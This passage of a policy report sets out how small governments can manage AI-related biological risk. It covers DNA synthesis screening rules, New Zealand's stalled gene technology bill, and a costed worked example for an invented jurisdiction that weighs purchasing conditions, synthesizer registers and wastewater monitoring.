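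Cooperation among AI safety institutes is one way to get such an agreement. Singapore and Kenya were founding members of the institutes' international network in November 2024, though neither hosts a leading developer. Experts at the 2025 Paris workshop that Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe also wanted joint testing methods and safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But the experts came from advanced industrial economies, so their proposals may miss what poorer governments need.

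For synthesis screening, a government can recognize another country's certification. Once the United States publishes its list of certified suppliers, other governments can tell their laboratories to buy from it, at almost no cost. A government should first check whether the certification covers orders shipped abroad, since the US policy takes effect only within the country's borders, according to Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 王. It should also accept equivalent evidence from suppliers that have no reason to apply for US certification because they don't sell to federally funded Americans.

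An international standard depends less on any one government. ISO 20688-2, published in 2024 by the International Organization for Standardization, is the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Countries don't have to adopt it. It covers gene fragments, genes and genomes, while a separate part of the series covers the production and quality of shorter pieces, up to about 250 bases. A purchasing rule based on ISO 20688-2 should therefore state its own minimum length, such as the 50 nucleotides in the British guidance. The government also has to decide what counts as proof of compliance, since a supplier's claim to follow the standard is only self-declaration.

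Mehta and Hopkins hope that countries will use trade agreements to recognize one another's screening certificates, so that a supplier needs only one certificate. This would suit small markets well, but it is still a proposal.

Mehta and Hopkins report that nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American. A local DNA supplier that wants an alternative can use the Common Mechanism, a shared screening tool from the nonprofit IBBIS. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it isn't seen as part of one country's system. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a paper on the tool, concludes that suppliers need further incentives to adopt screening, particularly outside the United States. A small government can provide an incentive by buying only from suppliers that screen.

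### Threat information and the INHR recommendations

Verified screeners will report flagged orders to American authorities under the US policy, presumably including orders from customers abroad. The customer's own government will learn of a suspicious order only if the American authorities pass the report on. The same applies when an AI developer bans a user and reports the case to the authorities it knows.

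INHR, an organization with offices in the United States and Geneva, published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* in December 2025. Its 20 recommendations draw on a dialogue among experts from China, the United States and other countries. One is that each government name a technical contact point to connect its national security, disease control and AI security bodies. Another is that each name a contact point for other governments. In a small administration, one office could do both jobs. A simple test is to send the office a harmless message on a Saturday night and measure how long a competent reply takes.

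INHR also recommends screening policies that cover DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, along with training for specialists and international sharing of threat information. It advises governments to "oversee or develop" the ability to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Small governments will mostly have to oversee testing done by others and ask them for the results. The recommendations cover only harms that could have a global impact, so a country more worried about laboratory accidents needs other advice.

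The endorsers include organizations from China, Russia, India, Poland, Guinea and the United States. Agreement among endorsers from rival countries suggests that a contact point would be politically acceptable almost anywhere. This agreement is weaker evidence that the measures work, because endorsement requires little of an organization, and some endorsers, such as IBBIS and Sentinel Bio, were already promoting screening.

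### Shared response capacity

Few small countries can afford a laboratory for every rare pathogen or a vaccine factory. But they can agree in advance with a foreign reference laboratory on who will ship samples, who will pay and who may publish the results. Such an agreement matters because early tests can target the wrong species of a virus, as they did in Congo during the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

Neighboring countries can also share an emergency team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten countries has a 5% chance of needing the team in a given year. If their emergencies are independent, two or more countries will need it in the same year in about 9% of years, so one team would usually be enough. But outbreaks spread to neighbors, and in a pandemic all ten would need it at once. Sharing therefore works much better for investigating local outbreaks than for supplying protective equipment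 or vaccines in a pandemic. For those supplies, a country needs its own stock or contracts with suppliers outside the region.

### New Zealand's stalled screening law

New Zealand is the only small country on Mehta and Hopkins' list of national screening policies. They attribute this to informal networks among officials in the countries that have acted, but there are too few cases for this explanation to be more than a suggestion.

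New Zealand's screening plans are part of a much larger reform of its rules on genetic modification. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment included compulsory screening among the options in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Reform of Gene Technology Regulation* (July 2024), but it did not know how many companies the overall reform would cover. A sensible first step for any small government would be to survey who sells and buys synthetic DNA.

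New Zealand's *Gene Technology Bill* leaves any screening requirements to later regulations. Under section 13A, these could require approval to supply synthetic DNA, make benchtop synthesizers or resell either. They could also cover the screening of sequences and customers, and companies could face penalties for breaking the rules. Including resellers makes sense in a country that imports most of its synthetic DNA, but a laboratory that orders directly from abroad, or imports a synthesizer for its own use, is not a reseller. *New Zealand proposes regulatory requirements for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2025), a forum post, interprets the screening duties as applying to suppliers and manufacturers based in New Zealand. If that is correct, funding conditions and import rules would still have to cover most purchases.

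The bill would also let a regulator adopt foreign or international standards by reference instead of writing its own. Changes to an adopted standard normally take legal effect in New Zealand only after an official notice, and a withdrawn standard stays in force until the regulator announces otherwise. This protects the country from sudden changes abroad, though a regulator with few staff could fall behind on updates. The bill allows automatic updating if the adopting document provides for it, and automatic updating would be better for lists of sequences of concern.

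None of this is in force. MBIE's *Regulation of gene technologies policy decisions*, a paper for the cabinet, estimated that the new system would begin operating by the end of 2025. The Health Committee reported on the bill in October 2025, after receiving almost 15,000 submissions. *Industry observers warn NZ is lagging behind amidst gene-tech indecision* (O'Neill, 2026) reports that by June 2026 both of the National Party's coalition partners opposed the bill in its current form. ACT objected to a Māori advisory committee, and New Zealand First was concerned about health, the environment and the loss of a market advantage.

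The November 2026 election left the bill's future more uncertain. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026), the governing parties now need the Opportunity Party's support for a majority. The party's *Gene Technology Policy* states that the bill has "significant problems that cannot be fixed at the margins", including unresolved questions about trade, liability and environmental risk. CNA's *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026) reports that there may have to be another election if the parties can't agree.

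These disputes are mainly about genetically modified organisms, so arguments that have little to do with screening have delayed it. A short, separate bill might have avoided them, although minor bills can also wait years for time in Parliament. A funding condition would not have needed legislation. BioTechNZ (2025), the biotechnology industry's association, describes plans to refocus New Zealand's seven public research institutes on four areas, one of which includes AI and synthetic biology. A condition on the funding of a few institutes could therefore cover many of the country's specialists.

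Screening met some resistance. The association, which also calls itself BioTech New Zealand, asked the committee to remove "restrictive provisions" on the import and use of synthetic nucleic acids. In September 2026 it launched a working group of researchers and companies in engineering biology (Sugue, 2026, *BioTech New Zealand launches engineering biology group*). Such a group could advise a government with few specialists, but officials should also consult people with no commercial interest in the rules.

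### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act, passed in 2005, requires a laboratory to get the health ministry's approval to hold the most dangerous listed agents and a permit to import them. This kind of law works without a local DNA industry, but it applies to the agents themselves, so it doesn't replace checks on DNA orders.

Switzerland contributes by hosting shared services. IBBIS is in Geneva, and the screening developer SecureDNA has a base in Basel. A small, politically neutral country may do more for global security this way than by regulating its own few suppliers.

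### Suppliers may leave a small market

A foreign supplier will accept a lot of paperwork to keep its American customers, but may not do the same for a country that buys very little. Fees could add to the supplier's costs. New Zealand's bill, for example, requires the minister to use fees and levies to recover any costs of running the system that the government doesn't fund. If screening oversight cost $300,000 a year, 300 suppliers would pay $1,000 each, but ten would pay $30,000 each, which could be more than some of them earn in the country.

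This is a prediction, since New Zealand's rules are not in force and nobody has seen how suppliers would respond. The prediction is most plausible for rules that require a separate local application, a local definition of dangerous sequences or a local test. A country that accepts an existing certificate requires almost nothing extra from suppliers. New Zealand's bill also lets the authorities waive fees, and it would be sensible to do so for suppliers that another government has already certified.

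If a supplier leaves, a public-health laboratory may have trouble getting the synthetic DNA it needs for a new diagnostic test during an outbreak. Before adopting a rule, the government should therefore ask the main suppliers whether they would keep supplying under it, and make sure at least two qualifying suppliers remain.

### Local researchers may be shut out

AI developers now reserve some biological capabilities for vetted users, and scientists in small countries may find it harder to pass the vetting. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some access on terms that favor American institutions. Developers' published rules describe who may apply but don't include acceptance rates by country, so the size of the problem is unknown.

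Some of this bias comes from a lack of evidence about the applicant, which a government can help supply. If it published a register of licensed laboratories, each with a named biosafety officer, a developer in California could check the register when an unfamiliar institute applies. DNA suppliers could use it too. The register would have to include new and small institutions, or it would reproduce the bias it was meant to correct. Developers would also have to trust it, which is more likely if several countries use the same format and remove laboratories that break the rules.

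A register can't help people who are barred because of their nationality. The US Commerce Department reportedly ordered that foreign nationals be barred from Anthropic's Fable model, and better paperwork at a foreign university would not have prevented that. Governments can raise the issue of access when negotiating trade and research agreements, and a regional group would have more influence than one country. Meanwhile, a health agency shouldn't rely on one restricted foreign model for an essential service. It should keep a tested alternative, such as an open-weight model on its own computers, even if the alternative is weaker.

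### Places without rules may attract people avoiding them

Zakaria and colleagues argue that uneven rules encourage people to send risky orders to the least regulated suppliers. They cite data from IBBIS, which found public evidence of screening at only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, "largely because few African countries have clear regulations around DNA synthesis".

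The interviews are better evidence about customer checks than about screening software. Researchers notice when a supplier asks them questions, but they can't see its software compare an ordinary sequence with a database, so some of these suppliers may screen more than their customers realize.

The argument applies most directly to countries with their own DNA suppliers. A country without any can't attract orders to a local manufacturer, but it might attract resellers, contract laboratories or buyers of used synthesizers. This is a reason for even the simplest rules to cover resellers and transfers of synthesizers.

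Zakaria and colleagues also warn that if governments demand the most advanced methods at once, suppliers in countries with little experience may not take part at all. They recommend starting with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks, record keeping and a named contact, then raising the standard over time. This approach is untested in practice, as they acknowledge, but it fits a country where one or two local companies make DNA for nearby universities.

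### Acting early or waiting for a larger market

Waiting to write technical rules has clear advantages. NIST hasn't finished the tests that the new US certification depends on, and the European Union's proposal could still change. A country that writes its own rules now may have to rewrite them within two years. Its few specialists would also spend time on definitions that larger agencies are already preparing.

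A larger market's standard can also disappear. The 2024 US framework lost its legal basis less than a year after publication. A country that had copied it would have been left with a rule that nobody maintained. New Zealand's provision on withdrawn standards would keep such a rule legally valid, but suppliers would have little reason to keep testing themselves against it.

One reason to act early is that legislation takes a long time. New Zealand's officials expected to need about a year and a half from analysis to operation, but more than two years later the country still has no law. Even after the bill passes, some provisions could take up to two more years to start. Zakaria and colleagues also argue that countries that start early build expertise and that latecomers face rising expectations. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

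How much a country loses by waiting depends on the measure. Large suppliers already screen many of the orders that its laboratories place, so delaying a detailed screening law by a year may make little difference. Delaying registration of benchtop synthesizers matters more, because every unregistered machine that arrives will be harder to trace later. The lack of a contact point could matter the first time a foreign agency or AI company has an urgent warning to pass on.

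A small government can begin with a machine register, a contact point and a simple purchasing condition, none of which needs its own technical standard. The purchasing condition should accept more than one kind of proof from the start, so that laboratories can still buy DNA if the United States changes its policy again. The government can also start work now on a law that lets a regulator adopt foreign standards, and leave the choice of standard until the American and European rules are settled.

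## A worked assessment for a small jurisdiction

With $2 million a year, a small government can set conditions on its laboratories' DNA purchases, register their synthesizers and monitor wastewater, but it can't afford to test AI models itself. This section uses an invented jurisdiction to show how officials could reach that conclusion and how much it depends on figures they would have to guess.

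The jurisdiction has two million people, three universities and about fifteen benchtop synthesizers, but no AI developer or DNA supplier. Its laboratories place 20,000 DNA orders a year.

### Count what exists

Invoices already contain most of the information. Each university's purchasing office can list a year of DNA orders by supplier, and the customs service can look for imported synthesizers. Private laboratories will need a short survey. Suppose the count shows that publicly funded laboratories place 75% of the orders, that about 600 researchers might need to prove their legitimacy to a foreign company, and that nobody has a complete list of the synthesizers. The health ministry adds the dates of its last few outbreaks and a list of the pathogens its laboratories can test for.

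The count can be rough, because the difference between 18,000 and 22,000 laboratory orders hardly matters. It does need to show whether the share going to suppliers that don't screen is closer to 2% or 20%, which matters a great deal.

### Note what foreign rules already cover

Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). At that rate, 4,000 of the jurisdiction's orders would be unscreened. But the estimate comes from a report on American policy, and a place that buys mainly from a few large suppliers could have far fewer unscreened orders. Officials can improve the estimate by asking the ten suppliers that receive the most orders how they screen.

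The number may also fall without local action if US market rules spread screening abroad, as Mehta and Hopkins expect. The last US requirements take effect in October 2027. A university with US federal funding should ask the funder whether those requirements apply to its purchases.

Foreign rules help less with synthesizers already in the country, since the US policy covers only new machines. Foreign institutes already test the leading AI models, so a national laboratory would largely repeat their work. Foreign rules would not help the jurisdiction detect outbreaks in its own cities.

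### List the options and find their costs

Officials consider six options: a purchasing condition for funded laboratories, a synthesizer register, an agreement to receive AI test results, a service that vouches for local researchers, wastewater monitoring, and a national AI testing laboratory.

The best published costs for a purchasing condition come from RAND's study of the European Union. A condition on EU research funding would cost European and national authorities about €16 million a year. The invented jurisdiction has about 1/225 of the EU's population, so its proportional share is $82,000 a year. Officials budget $100,000 because a small office can't hire a fraction of a person. They can copy much of the paperwork. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists purchasing guidance from the University of California, a sample attestation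 form, and a supplier list that the university shares with California State University.

A vouching service would confirm who a researcher is and where they work. In its answers to common questions, ASPR, the US health department's emergency-preparedness agency, already encourages customers who order sequences of concern to send suppliers proof of their legitimacy. There is no published cost for a national service, but RAND assumes €100 for each legitimacy check on a flagged order and says some companies now pay $20.

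Cost estimates for wastewater monitoring vary widely. *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* (Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ontario spent 15 million Canadian dollars on 59 sites in 2023–24. The province has about 14 million people, so the same spending per person would cost the jurisdiction $1.56 million. *Towards the institutionalization of wastewater surveillance for public health* (Baz-Lomba, Perälä and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27 European countries. Among the 13 that gave a figure, the median budget for COVID-19 monitoring was about €920,000, or $1.06 million.

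Officials can also estimate the annual cost from the cost per sample. *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* cites a survey of 12 programs in low- and middle-income countries, where the median cost was $465 per sample for programs that combine sewage collected over a period. At that rate, sampling eight treatment plants twice a week would cost $387,000 a year. *A Narrative Review of High Throughput Wastewater Sample Processing* estimates that weekly sampling at one plant costs €20,000 a year, which gives a similar total of $368,000 for the same eight plants sampled twice a week.

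A testing laboratory would cost far more. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, and that a senator criticized this as modest beside the British and Canadian budgets. The Australian funding averages about US$4.9 million a year. In October, Britain announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), more than 70 times the invented jurisdiction's annual budget.

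### Judge each option

In the table, a dagger (†) marks a figure invented for illustration, and any total calculated from one is also illustrative. The conversions assume a euro is worth $1.15, a Canadian dollar $0.73 and an Australian dollar $0.65. The judgments are given in words rather than scores because multiplying scores can change a ranking for no good reason.

| Option | Added effect in a year | Annual cost | Reliance on others | Ease of checking | Burden on research | Value if AI risk is smaller than feared |
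|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | 20,000† orders × 75%† × 20% = 3,000 more orders screened | $100,000† | High: suppliers and foreign certifiers | Easy: compare invoices with a supplier list | 3,000 × 0.01–0.11% = about 0 to 3 legitimate orders refused | Moderate: also prevents some accidents |
| Synthesizer register | 15† machines with a known owner and location | 15† × $2,000† = $30,000 | Low | Easy: visit every machine | One form and one visit per machine | Moderate: also supports safety inspections |
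| Agreement on AI test results | Better-informed decisions, no direct protection | One† specialist = $150,000† | Very high: a foreign institute must share | Hard | None | Low |
| Vouching service | Faster checks for up to 600† researchers | 600† × $115 + $81,000† = $150,000 | High: companies must accept it | Moderate: compare waiting times | Reduces it | Moderate: still speeds up DNA orders |
| Wastewater monitoring | Possibly several days' earlier warning | 8† plants × 104† samples × $465 = $387,000; European median $1.06 million; Ontario's spending per person $1.56 million | Low | Moderate: compare with dates of clinical reports | None | High |
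| National AI testing laboratory | Little beyond foreign tests | $4.9 million, based on Australia | High: developers must give access | Hard | None | Low |

Screening 3,000 more orders would be a large administrative change, but nearly all of those orders are harmless, so the number screened is a poor measure of safety. RAND estimates from its model that a funding condition would stop 6% of attacks, compared with 35% for a law covering the whole EU market and 1% for voluntary guidance. These figures are useful for comparing the three policies but depend heavily on assumptions about behavior.

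RAND also expects accidents to account for about half of the risk. Screening can stop a laboratory from obtaining genetic material from a dangerous pathogen it isn't approved to handle. RAND attributes about 60% of a funding condition's benefit to preventing accidents, so the condition would keep much of its value even if deliberate misuse were rarer than feared.

The burden on researchers looks small. Compliance staff at screening companies told RAND that, under stricter rules, they expected to flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release 95% to 99% of those after review. For 3,000 orders, that would mean 15 to 120 reviews and perhaps three refusals of legitimate work. The delays may matter more than the refusals, especially to a hospital laboratory, so officials should measure both.

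At these prices, wastewater monitoring would buy the jurisdiction earlier warning of a known disease, with only a modest chance of detecting something new. The European programs mainly look for known viruses, and Ontario's evaluation covered variants of a virus that laboratories could already identify. Six of the 27 European countries also monitored emerging pathogens, but these programs were small and exploratory, and some of their targets, such as measles and norovirus, were familiar.

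### Choose, and set a review date

The laboratory is the easiest option to reject. The jurisdiction's whole budget is smaller than even the 3.5 million Australian dollars that Australia gave its institute for one financial year, and the laboratory's staff would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

Officials adopt the purchasing condition and the register, which together use 6.5% of the budget. The register also fits the advice of Dettman and colleagues to prioritize enforcing existing protections on equipment. The official who runs the purchasing condition can also maintain the register.

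The case for the agreement on test results is less clear-cut, because the results reduce risk only if they change a decision. The agreement is worth $150,000 if the specialist also serves as the contact point for foreign agencies and AI companies, and if the partner institute agrees in writing to share unpublished biology results. If the partner offers only published reports, the jurisdiction can read those for free and needs only the contact point.

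Officials shouldn't start the vouching service until they know someone will use it. They can ask two AI developers and two DNA suppliers whether they would accept its confirmation in place of some of their own checks. If none would, researchers would complete one more form and gain nothing. Officials therefore hold back $150,000 until they have the answers.

For wastewater, they budget the European median of $1.06 million. The five commitments come to $1.49 million, which leaves $510,000 for following up alarms with confirmatory tests, investigators and the sequencing of samples from patients with unexplained illness. Governments can easily neglect this work. Baz-Lomba and colleagues found that, of the 15 European countries that had used wastewater monitoring at borders or large events, only three had formal guidelines for what to do after a positive result.

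The first review takes place in January 2028. By then the US screening requirements will have been in force for about three months, and the jurisdiction will have a year of its own data. Officials should hold the review sooner if the US government withdraws its policy or a main supplier stops delivering.

### Change the assumptions

If only 5% of orders are unscreened, the purchasing condition adds screening to 750 orders a year. The cost per newly screened order rises from $33 to $133, which is within the usual price range of a gene-length order. The condition would still be affordable, but it wouldn't justify a full-time official, since spot checks of invoices would be enough.

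A lower estimate of the pandemic risk matters more. RAND's summary gives the funding condition an average net benefit of €1.1 billion a year, but in its detailed results that is the figure for 2036, and the ten-year average is €780 million (€920 million in benefits minus €140 million in costs). That average assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of an event about as harmful as COVID-19, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey of experts. However, the survey question was about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, a much lower threshold. A later panel's median estimate was 0.2%.

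If the benefits shrink in proportion to the risk, a 0.2% chance reduces them to about €184 million, only slightly more than the costs. If the expected harm were another quarter lower, there would be no net benefit. Sentinel Bio, which promotes screening, helped fund the study. That is a good reason to check which assumptions the result depends on, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

RAND counts only harm to the EU, where a policy covers many orders and protects many people. With 1/225 of the EU's population, the jurisdiction would have roughly 1/225 of the orders and suffer 1/225 of the harm. Its own benefit would therefore be about 1/50,000 (1/225 × 1/225) of €920 million, or €18,000 a year, which is much less than the condition costs. If officials also count the benefit to everyone in the EU, the figure is about €4 million a year.

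The purchasing condition therefore mainly contributes to other countries' safety. That is still a good reason to spend 5% of the budget on it, since the jurisdiction relies on other countries to do the same. But officials shouldn't tell their parliament that the domestic benefits alone justify the spending.

Wastewater monitoring is different because local residents receive most of the benefit. Sahakyan and colleagues modeled a ten-year program with one outbreak like the Omicron wave of COVID-19. They counted it as cost-effective at up to 50,000 Canadian dollars per additional year of healthy life. Ontario's program met this standard if it gave at least three days' extra warning. The researchers assumed the warning times rather than measuring them, and also assumed that restrictions would then reduce transmission by 75%.

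When the estimate is scaled to two million people, three days' warning would justify spending up to $3.5 million a year, even if the outbreak came only in the tenth year. One day's warning would justify up to $1.2 million, which is slightly more than the jurisdiction's monitoring budget but less than the $1.57 million cost of monitoring and follow-up together. In that case, the program would be worth its full cost only if the follow-up money also helped with other diseases, which it probably would.

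The result also depends on how severe outbreaks are. For a virus that spread less easily, like the later XBB variant, Ontario's program was cost-effective only with at least six outbreaks a decade. Testing the same samples for more viruses could improve the program's value at little cost. The European countries that reported separate budgets spent a median of €50,000 a year on influenza and other respiratory viruses, and €40,000 on polio and related viruses.

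Rejecting the laboratory and keeping the register are the most robust choices, because no plausible change in these figures would reverse either. The purchasing condition is robust as a cheap contribution to international safety, but not as a way to save money at home. The value of wastewater monitoring depends on the length of the warning and the severity of outbreaks, and hardly at all on AI. The value of the agreement on test results depends more on AI risk than that of anything else the jurisdiction buys. If the budget fell to $1 million, officials could still afford the first three measures and the $387,000 version of wastewater monitoring, leaving $333,000 for follow-up.

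### Questions for anyone proposing a measure

Officials without specialist training can learn a great deal from how a proposer answers these questions:

- What exactly would become less likely? Batalis warns that without clearly defined harms, governments struggle to set priorities or to design and test safeguards. "Biological risk" is too vague an answer.
- How many orders, machines, researchers or patients here would it affect that no existing measure covers? A national or global percentage is only a starting point.
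- Which assumption would change your recommendation if it were wrong, and how wrong would it have to be? RAND publishes such break-even points for a mandatory EU law, and other proposers can do the same.
- How much of the benefit would go to our own residents? A measure that mostly helps other countries may be worth adopting, but it belongs in a different part of the budget debate.
- Who acts when the measure produces a warning, and have you included their salaries?
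- What would we still have if the foreign partner withdrew?
- What should we stop funding to pay for this?
- Who funded the evidence, and has anyone without an interest in the measure checked it?
- What result would persuade you to end the measure, and when will we have it? Monrad and colleagues are willing to reconsider DNA screening, and officials can expect the same of other advocates.

### Indicators to review each year

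Each measure needs an indicator that could show it is failing. The number of forms completed or meetings held will rise whether or not the measure works. The thresholds below are invented, and officials should set their own before the first results arrive.

| Measure | What to record | Reason to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing condition | Share of sampled invoices from qualifying suppliers; price and delivery time | Share below 90%†, or deliveries five† days slower than before |
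| Synthesizer register | Machines found on visits or in import records, compared with the register | More than one† unregistered machine |
| Agreement on AI test results | Unpublished findings received and decisions they changed | No changed decision in two† years |
| Vouching service, if started | Time to approval by foreign companies, with and without the service | Less than a week† saved on average |
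| Wastewater monitoring | Days between the wastewater signal and the first clinical report; false alarms; time until someone acted | Less than one† day's extra warning over three† outbreaks |

The table includes price and delivery time because the purchasing condition is failing if scientists start waiting weeks for ordinary DNA, even if every invoice complies. The government should publish only national totals to avoid exposing weak suppliers.

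Some indicators will take years to become informative. With one or two outbreaks a year, the jurisdiction may not know until 2029 whether wastewater testing gives useful warning. An exercise can test the response to a positive result sooner. The laboratory reports an invented positive to the duty officer, and officials record how long someone takes to order a confirmatory test.
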